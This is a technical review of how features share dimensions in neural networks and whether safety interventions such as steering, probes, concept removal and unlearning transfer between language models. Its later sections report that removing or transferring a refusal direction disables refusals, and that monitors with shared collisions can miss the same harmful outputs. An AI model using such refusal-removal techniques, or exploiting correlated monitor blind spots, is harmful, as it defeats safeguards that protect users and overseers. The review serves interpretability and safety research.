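Scherlis and colleagues analysed a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. The most important features each got a full dimension, the least important got none, and those in between shared dimensions. Features can share only if their kurtosis *k*, a measure of how rare and extreme their values are, is above 3. The least important features that share are (*k* − 1)/2 times less important than the least important features that get a full dimension. For a feature that is 0 in 99% of inputs and otherwise equally likely to be positive or negative with a fixed size, *k* is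 100, so features share dimensions across about a fiftyfold range of importance.

In this network, the expected loss depends only on each feature's importance, kurtosis and capacity, and on the length of its direction. Two arrangements with the same lengths and capacities therefore have the same expected loss, even if different features collide. So importance can explain why the same features are crowded in two models, but not why each one collides with the same features in both.

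### Twelve features can form 10,395 sets of pairs

Suppose a network stores twelve features in six dimensions as six opposite pairs. If the features are equally common, equally important and independent, every way of pairing them is equally good. The first feature can have any of eleven partners, the next unpaired feature any of nine, and so on, which gives 11 × 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 10,395 possible pairings.

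If two training runs each end in a random pairing of 12 features, any given pair from one run has a 1 in 11 chance of appearing in the other. The runs share 6/11 of a pair on average. They share no pairs about 58% of the time and all six once in 10,395 times. The average stays close to half a pair as the number of features grows, even with 4,096 features, when each run has 2,048 pairs.

Two runs share more collisions by chance when their features are more crowded. If the same twelve features form four triangles in eight dimensions, each run has twelve colliding pairs, and two runs share 2.2 of them on average. A shuffled baseline already accounts for this, since it keeps each model's number of collisions the same.

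Correlations between features can favor one pairing over others that would otherwise be equally good. In the twelve-feature networks of Prieto and colleagues, the members of each opposite pair were anti-correlated. If each feature always pairs with the one across the circle, only one of the 10,395 possible pairings remains. Prieto and colleagues did not report whether networks with different seeds learned the same pairs.

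### Wider models should have weaker overlaps

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies how overlap changes with width, *d*. In the paper's toy networks, the mean squared overlap between features was proportional to 1/*d*. The same relation held between token vectors in the output layers of four families of language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia.

This is close to the lower bound on the mean squared cosine, (*n* − *d*)/(*d*(*n* − 1)), which approaches 1/*d* when features far outnumber dimensions. For 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, the bound is 98% of 1/*d*. Random directions also give 1/*d*, so the result does not show that models arrange their tokens in any particular way. In the toy networks, the most frequent features overlapped with one another nearly equally, so no pair of them stood out as a collision.

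Liu and colleagues argue that this shrinking overlap helps explain why larger language models have lower loss. If interference causes most of the loss, the loss should fall roughly as 1/*d*, and they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in language models. Shi and colleagues point out that the overlap measurements treat tokens as features and cover only the output layer. They also note that the toy networks' exponent changes when feature frequencies fall steeply enough, so the match does not establish that interference causes the loss throughout a model.

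Under this relation, doubling the width should reduce the typical cosine between colliding features by a factor of √2. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, so the typical cosine would fall from 0.044 to 0.016. If every overlap shrank in proportion, a cosine of 0.4 in the small model would be only 0.14 in the large one, and steering along one of the two directions would change the reading along the other by about a third as much. So the small gains that Gong and colleagues found in larger models would not be surprising even if the same pairs did overlap.

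Individual pairs need not follow the average. If a cosine of 0.4 persists in a model with 4,096 dimensions, it is about 26 standard deviations above the average for random directions, compared with nine in a model with 512 dimensions. This makes crowding an even less likely explanation, and a correlation in the text or a shared mean direction more plausible. Comparing models of different widths could help separate collisions caused by limited space from those with other causes.

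### Features can share a neuron by chance

Features can also collide when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a research report by Lecomte and colleagues, demonstrates this with an autoencoder that has at least as many neurons as features. Each input contains one feature, which the network reconstructs through a ReLU. Training also penalizes the sum of the neurons' absolute activations, which favors representing each feature with few neurons.

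Each feature starts with small random weights to all neurons. Reconstruction makes each weight grow at a rate proportional to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights at the same constant rate. If *w* is the feature's vector of weights and *λ* is the strength of the penalty, the two effects balance for a weight of size

*θ* = *λ* / (1 − ‖*w*‖²).

Weights above the threshold grow, and those below it shrink to zero. For example, if *λ* is 0.01, the threshold is 0.1 when ‖*w*‖² is 0.9 and 0.5 when ‖*w*‖² reaches 0.98. As the threshold rises, more weights fall below it until only one is left, usually the one that started largest.

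With *d* neurons, two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/*d*. What happens next depends on the signs of those weights:

- If the signs are the same, each feature produces a false positive reading for the other. Training shrinks the weights until at least one of the features has to use another neuron.
- If the signs are opposite, the false readings are negative and the ReLU removes them. The collision causes no error, so nothing pushes the features apart.

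In the second case, the two directions are opposite, with a cosine of −1, so they also collide in the Gram matrix. A rotation alone therefore doesn't explain the neuron's mixed response.

### How many chance collisions should there be?

There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1/*d* chance of starting on the same neuron and a 1/2 chance of having opposite signs there. The expected number of lasting collisions is therefore

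*n*(*n* − 1)/2 × 1/*d* × 1/2 ≈ *n*²/(4*d*).

For 256 features, the formula gives about 64 collisions with 256 neurons and 4 with 4,096 neurons. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range and found that the number of polysemantic neurons followed the formula, with the constant of 1/4 "fairly accurate".

The formula gives the number of feature pairs, but the experiment counted neurons. The derivation is therefore most reliable for wide layers, where the two numbers are close. With 4,096 neurons, about 3.9 should start with at least one feature of each sign, compared with 4 pairs. With 256 neurons, several features often start on the same neuron, and only about 40 neurons should have both signs, compared with 64 pairs. Features that are outcompeted on one neuron can later move to another, which could make up some of the difference.

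Adding neurons is an inefficient way to remove these collisions. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 neurons in a network with 256 features, and 25 million in a network with 10,000 features.

### Two seeds should share almost none of them

With *n* features and *d* neurons, each pair of features has a 1/(2*d*) chance of a lasting collision in each run. If two runs start from independent random weights, a pair has a 1/(4*d*²) chance of colliding in both, so the runs share about *n*²/(8*d*²) collisions on average. With 256 features and 256 neurons, each run has about 64 collisions, but the two runs share only 0.12 on average. With the same 256 features and 4,096 neurons, they share about 0.0005.

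Two runs with the same starting weights should instead share most of their chance collisions. This would fit the finding that subliminal learning is stronger between Pythia models with a shared initialisation, although shared starting weights could also produce that result without any collisions.

If only one feature is present at a time, as the report assumes, a collision between opposite directions causes no error. A reader commenting on the report predicted that these collisions would mostly disappear if features sometimes occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues replied that unrelated features rarely occur together. If two independent features each occur in one input in 10,000, their collision would cause an error in only one input in 100 million, so separating them would barely reduce the training loss. Training should separate common features more easily.

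Language models also don't usually train with a penalty on absolute activations. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later paper on the same work, shows that random noise in the neurons can have a similar effect. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues similarly found in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that training with noise makes neurons fire rarely and specialise in particular features. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also adds noise to individual neurons, so it might preserve chance collisions too, but there appears to be no direct test of this.

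Lecomte and colleagues propose removing a chance collision by duplicating the neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and continuing training. If the collision was incidental, each copy might take over one feature. They had not tried this, but it could also help identify which collisions in a trained model arose by chance.

### Weight decay favours collisions that follow the text

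Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights. Unlike a penalty on absolute activations, it does not favour the neuron axes. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same squared length, but the absolute values of their components add up to 1 and 1.41.

Prieto and colleagues explain that weight decay favours some arrangements of features over others. If a network relies on a ReLU to filter out interference, each feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about the number of features. If it instead stores the strongest patterns of correlation, as PCA does, the squared lengths add up to only the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, the totals would be about 10,000 and 800. In the earlier example with *December*, *Christmas* and *dog*, the total is 2 for the PCA solution and 3 for the triangle.

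The network with the lower total relies on constructive interference, so it reconstructs features accurately only if they are sufficiently correlated. When the data allow this solution, weight decay pushes the network towards it, which would explain why weight decay restored the clusters of related words in the wider bag-of-words networks.

A network can place a word near related words without representing it accurately. In the bag-of-words experiments, words still clustered by meaning when the network explained less than 30% of their variance. With 200 dimensions, terms from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate groups even though the network reconstructed many of them poorly. Collisions between related concepts could therefore recur even for rare words that each model barely represents.

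Since the text determines the PCA solution, stronger weight decay should make collisions more similar across seeds. Prieto and colleagues did not test this. Weight decay also affects how much superposition there is, and Liu and colleagues used it to control the degree of overlap in their toy networks.

### Adam treats the neuron axes differently from other directions

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that some axes of the residual stream are special in trained models, even though the architecture treats all directions alike. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts each weight's step size according to the recent size of its gradient.

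This scaling depends on the axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Ordinary gradient descent takes a step proportional to (3, 1), while Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1) because it scales both entries to the same size. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again steps along (1, 1). Rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0), a different direction from Adam's original step. Gradient descent steps in the same direction with or without the rotation.

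The same applies to a whole training run. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that if a network's parameters are rotated before training and the rotation is undone afterward, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) produces the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) extended the comparison to nine optimisers. Its main test was to reconstruct a matrix from too few measurements, so that many solutions fit equally well. Starting near zero, gradient descent favoured low-rank solutions, which are built from a few strong patterns. Adam did not, though it gradually regained this preference when weights shared their scaling factors. In transformers, two models that initially differed only by a rotation diverged from the first training step under Adam.

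Random starts differ in how their vectors lie relative to the axes, and Adam's updates depend on this. If two starts differ only by a rotation, and the rest of the network is rotated to match, gradient descent leads to the same Gram matrix from both, but Adam can lead to different cosines. Adam could therefore make collisions vary more between seeds, particularly where many arrangements have almost the same loss. If one Gram matrix is clearly best, as in the simplified word2vec model, any optimiser that trains the network well enough should reach it.

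### No experiment tracks collisions across optimisers

Optimisers affect which features a network learns as well as their coordinates. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports systematic differences between networks trained with SGD, Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser, using the same architectures and training budgets. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes an image task that a network could solve using either a digit or a pixel. On the same training data, the network trained with SGD relied more on the digit, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel.

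If a feature's strength affects how much capacity it gets, changing the optimiser could also change which features share dimensions. But neither study examined pairs of overlapping features, and no published experiment appears to vary the optimiser while tracking which pairs collide.

Comparing bag-of-words networks across seeds, as proposed earlier, could fill this gap if one also trained them with SGD, Adam and Muon, with and without weight decay. The networks would need to reach similar reconstruction errors, since otherwise a difference in collisions might only mean that one optimiser had made less progress. Agreement between seeds under the same optimiser would be the baseline for agreement between optimisers.

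The table shows what each explanation predicts when one property changes and the others stay as constant as possible. Most of these predictions are extrapolated from toy networks.

| Explanation | New seed | New corpus | Larger width | New optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing bounds | Same minimum overlap, partners not predicted | Same minimum overlap, partners not predicted | Lower average minimum, partners not predicted | Same minimum overlap, partners not predicted |
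| Correlations in the text | Mostly the same partners | Partners change where correlations change | Related concepts move apart, often the most frequent first | Mostly the same partners if training finds the best solution |
| Chance in the starting weights | Almost all partners change | Many partners stay the same if the starting weights do | Almost all partners change and collisions become rarer | Some partners may stay the same if the starting weights do |
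| Weight decay | Related concepts overlap more consistently | Partners follow the new correlations | Related concepts stay clustered at larger widths | Removing weight decay weakens the clusters |
| Adam's dependence on the axes | Cosines can change even if the new start is only a rotation of the old one | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | Cosines can change even with the same text and starting weights |

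## Would a safety intervention built on one model work on another?

Many safety interventions use feature directions to steer a model towards refusing harmful requests, probe for false answers, or remove an unwanted concept. If the same collisions recur in every model, an intervention that disturbs an unrelated feature in one model should disturb it in the others too, so developers could test for these side effects in just one model. Otherwise, they need to test each model. Recurring collisions would not guarantee that the intervention achieves its purpose in another model.

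### From overlap to side effect

Steering along the direction of feature *i* with strength *a* adds *a* times that direction to the activations. If all directions have length 1, this changes the reading for feature *j* by *a* times the cosine between the two directions. For example, a strength of 8 and a cosine of 0.4 add 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 to the reading for *j*. If that reading is usually about 3 when *j* is present, later layers may respond as if *j* were present.

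An intervention can have its intended effect in two models but different side effects. Suppose we carry the direction of *i* into a second model without any error. The reading for *i* still rises by 8, as intended, but the change in *j* depends on the cosine between *i* and *j* in the second model. The change is 3.2 if the collision recurs and −3.2 if the cosine is −0.4. If the directions are random in 4,096 dimensions, the change is typically about 0.1, positive or negative.

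A probe along *i* also picks up *j* in proportion to the same cosine, so *j* can cause a false alarm. Removing concept *i* by subtracting each activation vector's component along *i* also removes part of *j*. The reading along *j*'s own direction falls to 1 − cosine² of its original value, or 84% at a cosine of 0.4.

| Intervention on *i* | Side effect at cosine 0.4 | Side effect at cosine 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
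| Steering with strength 8 | Reading for *j* rises by 3.2 | Reading for *j* rises by 0.8 |
| Probe, when only *j* is present with value 5 | Probe reads 2 instead of 0 | Probe reads 0.5 instead of 0 |
| Removing the direction | *j* loses 16% of its reading | *j* loses 1% of its reading |

### Cosines alone forecast side effects poorly

This calculation assumes that the model reads each feature along the feature's own direction. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested how well cosines predict the side effects of steering in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered two Gemma 3 models and one Qwen2.5 model towards about 50 behaviours each, such as concision or thoroughness, and had another language model score the resulting texts on 67 behaviours.

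Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random steering directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points. But the cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several alternative similarity measures explained 23%. Developers sometimes use a steering direction's cosine with the refusal direction as a safety check, but it had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal.

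One reason is that side effects between two behaviours often depend on which one is steered. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The effects had opposite signs like this in 18% to 26% of pairs with significant effects both ways. A cosine is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it cannot predict both effects correctly. The table of overlaps between readout directions and feature directions can, because it need not be symmetric. Behaviours such as thoroughness also probably involve many features, whereas the calculation above concerns two.

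Overlap between directions predicts an intervention's side effects on single words better if the directions account for what later layers do with the change. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated a J-lens vector for each word, which is the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many texts. When they steered 19 language models towards one word at a time, the overlap (inner product) between J-lens vectors predicted the changes in the probabilities of other words with an average rank correlation of 0.70. With shuffled words, the correlation was at most 0.04.

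*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also suggests that overlap matters. Weak steering sometimes improved a model's performance on measures it was not meant to affect, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed those gains. General damage from disturbing the activations would not normally reverse with the direction of steering.

### Steering vectors need a map between the models

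Two models usually have different coordinate frames and often different widths, so a steering vector can't simply be copied from one to the other. *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that in the nine versions of Pythia-70M that McCann compared, steering vectors copied from another seed had the opposite of their intended effect. The small bracket-matching models shared their input and output weights in this test. Among the directions copied between them, one tied to a shared output weight worked fully, another needed about four times the strength, and a third had the reverse effect.

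A random rotation explains why a copied vector fails, but not why its effect would consistently reverse. In 512 dimensions, the copied vector's cosine with the correct direction would be about 0.04 in magnitude and equally likely to be positive or negative. McCann predicted that rotating the steering vectors before applying them would improve their effects, but did not report a test.

Murphy and Brostow ran such a test on 17 larger models from five families. They fitted a rotation to the J-lens vectors of 6,000 words and used it to map the vectors of 300 other words from one model to another. In the late layers, the mapped vector made its word the most likely one about as reliably as the receiving model's own vector did. They also used a rotation fitted to single-word activations to map vectors for behavioural traits between instruction-tuned models. On average, these mapped vectors had 57%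 of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

Other studies use a general linear map instead of a rotation. Oozeer and colleagues showed in 2025 that steering vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour) can transfer between models of up to 3 billion parameters. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, note that those maps were trained on data from the task, and examine how much the choice of data matters. They fitted maps for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned models, which came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each map predicts one model's activations from the other's on the same unlabelled prompts.

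They measured recovery, which is the transferred direction's effect divided by that of the target model's own direction. Besides refusal, they used two sets of multiple-choice questions to test a direction that scores answers by correctness.

| Carried direction | Map fitted to ordinary questions | Map also fitted to task prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Adding refusal | 54% | 102% |
| Removing refusal | 71% | 82% |
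| Scoring answers, ARC | 16% | 88% |
| Scoring answers, TruthfulQA | 77% | 98% |

*Recovery as reported by Armstrong and colleagues.*

Random directions recovered at most 1% of the effect of adding refusal, and a map fitted only to arithmetic word problems recovered 2%. The arithmetic map failed because the fitting method penalises large entries, so the map sends to zero any direction along which its training prompts never vary. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if two models correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, the expected error in the transferred direction comes only from the part of that direction that the map's training data do not cover.

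These results show that the models share a refusal direction, but transferring it saves little work. A direction built in the target model from 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts recovered 97% of the effect, while one transferred from another model using the same prompts recovered 103%. Transfer was more useful for scoring answers, where finding a direction in the target model normally requires labelled examples.

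Other results are less encouraging. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors that steer a model's output language between two sizes of Gemma 2. For Bulgarian and English, accuracy in the smaller model was 31% with its own vector and 1% with the transferred one. More common languages transferred better, which would be consistent with the coverage explanation if the texts used to fit the map contained little Bulgarian. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Syed (2026) transferred a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families and found that random directions changed the behaviour about as much as the transferred one.

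A steering vector transferred from another model can also perform as well as the target model's own because neither has much effect. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Agarwal in which transferred vectors succeeded in 71.0% of cases and the target's own vectors in 68.0%, against a baseline of 65.7%. The advantage of the transferred vectors was not statistically significant.

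### Probes may carry over better than steering

Transferring a probe from model A to model B requires a map from B's activations to A's. If a matrix *M* predicts A's activations from B's, then applying A's probe *w* to the predicted activations gives *w*ᵀ(*Mh*) = (*M*ᵀ*w*)ᵀ*h*, where *h* is B's activation vector. The transferred probe is therefore *M*ᵀ*w*, apart from a constant. A steering vector is a change in A's activations, so transferring it requires a map from A to B.

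In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared how well probes and steering vectors transfer between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. They fitted the maps between models on neutral text and tested truthfulness and sentiment. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect, and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 comparisons.

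Part of this difference comes from the scale. The target's own probes were nearly perfect, and near the top of the scale even a clear loss of separation between the classes lowers the score by only a few points. On a scale without this ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79% and did better than steering in 9 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

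The steering strengths were adjusted so that all vectors changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same average amount. This prevents a vector from outperforming the others merely because it disturbs the model more. It does not show which features each vector disturbs, since two vectors could cause equally large changes in entirely different predictions.

A probe that transfers to a second model could also produce the same false alarms there. If "mentions a weapon" and "mentions a recipe" collided in both models, a weapons probe would flag recipes in both. Its average accuracy could still be high if the test texts contained few recipes, so the probe should also be tested on texts with the features that cause false alarms in the first model.

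### Concept removal and unlearning

Removing a direction throughout a model is harder than adding one, because the direction must be correct in every block. Armstrong and colleagues first took a direction from one layer and removed it from all of them, which gave the 82% recovery in the table. When they fitted a map for every block and removed a separate carried direction from each, recovery rose to 101% of what the target's own per-block directions achieved.

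Removing the refusal direction can have different side effects in different models. Removing Gemma-2-27B's own refusal direction stopped it from refusing, but also made all of its answers repetitive. None of the nine other models that could be tested had this problem in more than half of its answers, so a developer who had tested the removal only on those nine would not have expected it. The experiment does not establish that a collision caused the repetition.

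Unlearning changes a model's weights so that it loses some knowledge or ability. In the simplest case, we edit a layer's output weights so that it can no longer write along *i*. As with concept removal, everything else the layer writes also loses its component along *i*, so a feature whose cosine with *i* is 0.4 loses 16% of its reading. Most unlearning methods train the model further, which changes the weights in more complicated ways and could affect collisions in ways this calculation does not cover.

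Copying the weight change itself to another model is harder. A weight matrix connects particular neurons and directions, so both would have to be matched to their counterparts in the other model. McCann tried to align the weights of the small bracket-matching models, but even the best alignment had an error about 280 times the chosen threshold. *Features of SAEs are universal* concludes that weight edits do not transfer even where rotated steering vectors should. Developers can still repeat the unlearning procedure on a second model with the same training examples, and check for the side effects seen in the first.

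### Do side effects carry over too?

Murphy and Brostow provide the most direct evidence. They steered each of 17 language models towards 300 words, one at a time, using the model's own vectors. They recorded how the log-probabilities of about 2,200 other words changed, then compared these changes between models from different families. Before comparing, they subtracted each word's average change so that words that rise under any steering would not create false agreement.

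The rank correlation between two models' side effects averaged 0.44 to 0.51 for J-lens vectors and 0.62 to 0.68 for vectors computed from activations. These values are far above those for shuffled words, so side effects in one model help predict side effects in another.

Side effects measured in one model do not predict those in a second accurately enough to replace tests on the second model. If the changes in the two models follow a joint bell curve with a rank correlation of 0.65, a shortlist of the strongest tenth of side effects in the first model would include a little over 40% of the strongest tenth in the second. With a correlation of 0.45, it would include about 30%, compared with 10% by chance.

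Vectors carried over from the source model agreed more closely with the receiving model's own vectors, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.78 when the map between models was a rotation and 0.78 to 0.85 when it was a general linear map. Both vectors act on the receiving model, so this comparison mainly shows that the carried vector points in roughly the right direction. It does not show that the source model has the same side effects.

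Much of the agreement probably comes from related words, since steering towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburettor" in any competent model. Murphy and Brostow did not analyse unrelated pairs separately, so their results do not show that accidental collisions recur. They did check whether simple word statistics explain why the angles between J-lens vectors are similar in different models. Removing what word co-occurrence and a standard set of word vectors could predict lowered the similarity score only from 0.78 to 0.72, where 1 means identical relative angles. Larger training texts contain much finer statistics than these, so the remaining agreement could still come from the text.

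The angles in these comparisons are also better defined than they seemed in the earlier example of stretched activations. Most language models rescale the activation vector to a standard length before each block uses it. Murphy and Brostow prove that, with this rescaling, stretching one axis changes the model's computation in a way that adjusting the linear readouts cannot undo. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling leave the computation intact. The angles within each model are therefore fixed, but they can still differ between models.

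The main pattern of side effects also seems to recur for broader behaviours. In all three models that Ong and colleagues tested, a single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation, and it mostly contrasted longer, more detailed answers with shorter ones. But safety-related behaviours were affected differently in the two model families. So testing an intervention on one model might reveal that it lengthens answers across models, but miss its effect on refusals in another family.

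### Shared collisions could create shared weaknesses

If side effects carry over between models, weaknesses might too. Some adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs described earlier, also work on models they weren't designed for, and interference could explain this. Each small change activates a feature that overlaps slightly with the target feature, and these overlaps can add up. If 100 features each gain 0.1 and have a cosine of 0.05 with the target, together they would add 0.5 to its reading.

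In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, adversarial changes carried over more often between networks with similar collisions, and the training data determined how similar the collisions were. When the input features were independent, networks with different seeds arranged them differently, and adversarial changes had their lowest success rate, 5%. Correlating the features in pairs raised the rate to 33%, and linking all of them in a circle raised it to 98%. In networks with enough dimensions to keep all classes apart, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

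They then trained vision transformers to classify photographs. The overlaps between class directions had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 across training seeds, which suggests that most of the arrangement recurs. The overall correlation can be high even if a few neighbouring classes change between runs, as some did in the CIFAR-10 networks of Nielsen and colleagues. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to overlap, so these results are again mainly evidence about related concepts.

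Interference explained the adversarial changes best when the classes shared few dimensions. With ten classes in two dimensions, the overlaps predicted a change's effect on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten dimensions the correlation was 0.16. Large language models have many dimensions but also far more features, so we can't infer directly from either figure how vulnerable they are.

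Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested how training for robustness affects superposition. They trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, some on adversarial examples as well as ordinary data. In the pair they compared, the robust network had about half as much average interference as the ordinary one. However, the arrangement of overlaps was very similar in robust and ordinary networks. If this held in larger models, adversarial training would reduce interference but leave the overlaps just as similar across models.

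Gorton and Lewis found that SAEs reconstructed activations better in more robust versions of ResNet18, a real image classifier. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, but the evidence is indirect because they could not measure the interference itself. They also did not test language models.

### Reusable defences and common flaws

The main benefit of recurring collisions for developers would be less testing. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 generated texts per model to measure the side effects of steering, and scored each text on all 67 behaviours. If the results applied to other models, developers could reuse them and concentrate on the few interventions that look risky. The correlations that Murphy and Brostow found are high enough to help developers decide what to test first, but not high enough to justify skipping the tests.

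Recurring collisions could help attackers more than defenders. A developer can always test its own model, even if that is expensive. An outsider usually cannot inspect a closed model, but can search an open one for inputs that exploit its collisions. If the closed model has the same collisions, those inputs may work on it too. So far, the evidence that interference makes such inputs transferable comes from toy networks. Gong and colleagues found small gains with prompts in language models, but those gains have other possible explanations.

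Interventions on activations add less risk, because they require access to the target model's internals. Armstrong and colleagues found that a refusal direction carried over from another model can remove most of the refusals that the target's own direction removes. But they point out that anyone with the access needed to use it could also find the target's own direction.

Shared flaws are especially harmful when one model monitors another. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of harmful outputs. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same output only 0.1% of the time. If the errors come from a collision that all three share, they miss the same 10%, and the second and third monitors add nothing. A developer who wants independent checks would therefore need to test whether the monitors fail on the same inputs, because training them from different seeds, or even using different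 model families, may not make their errors independent.
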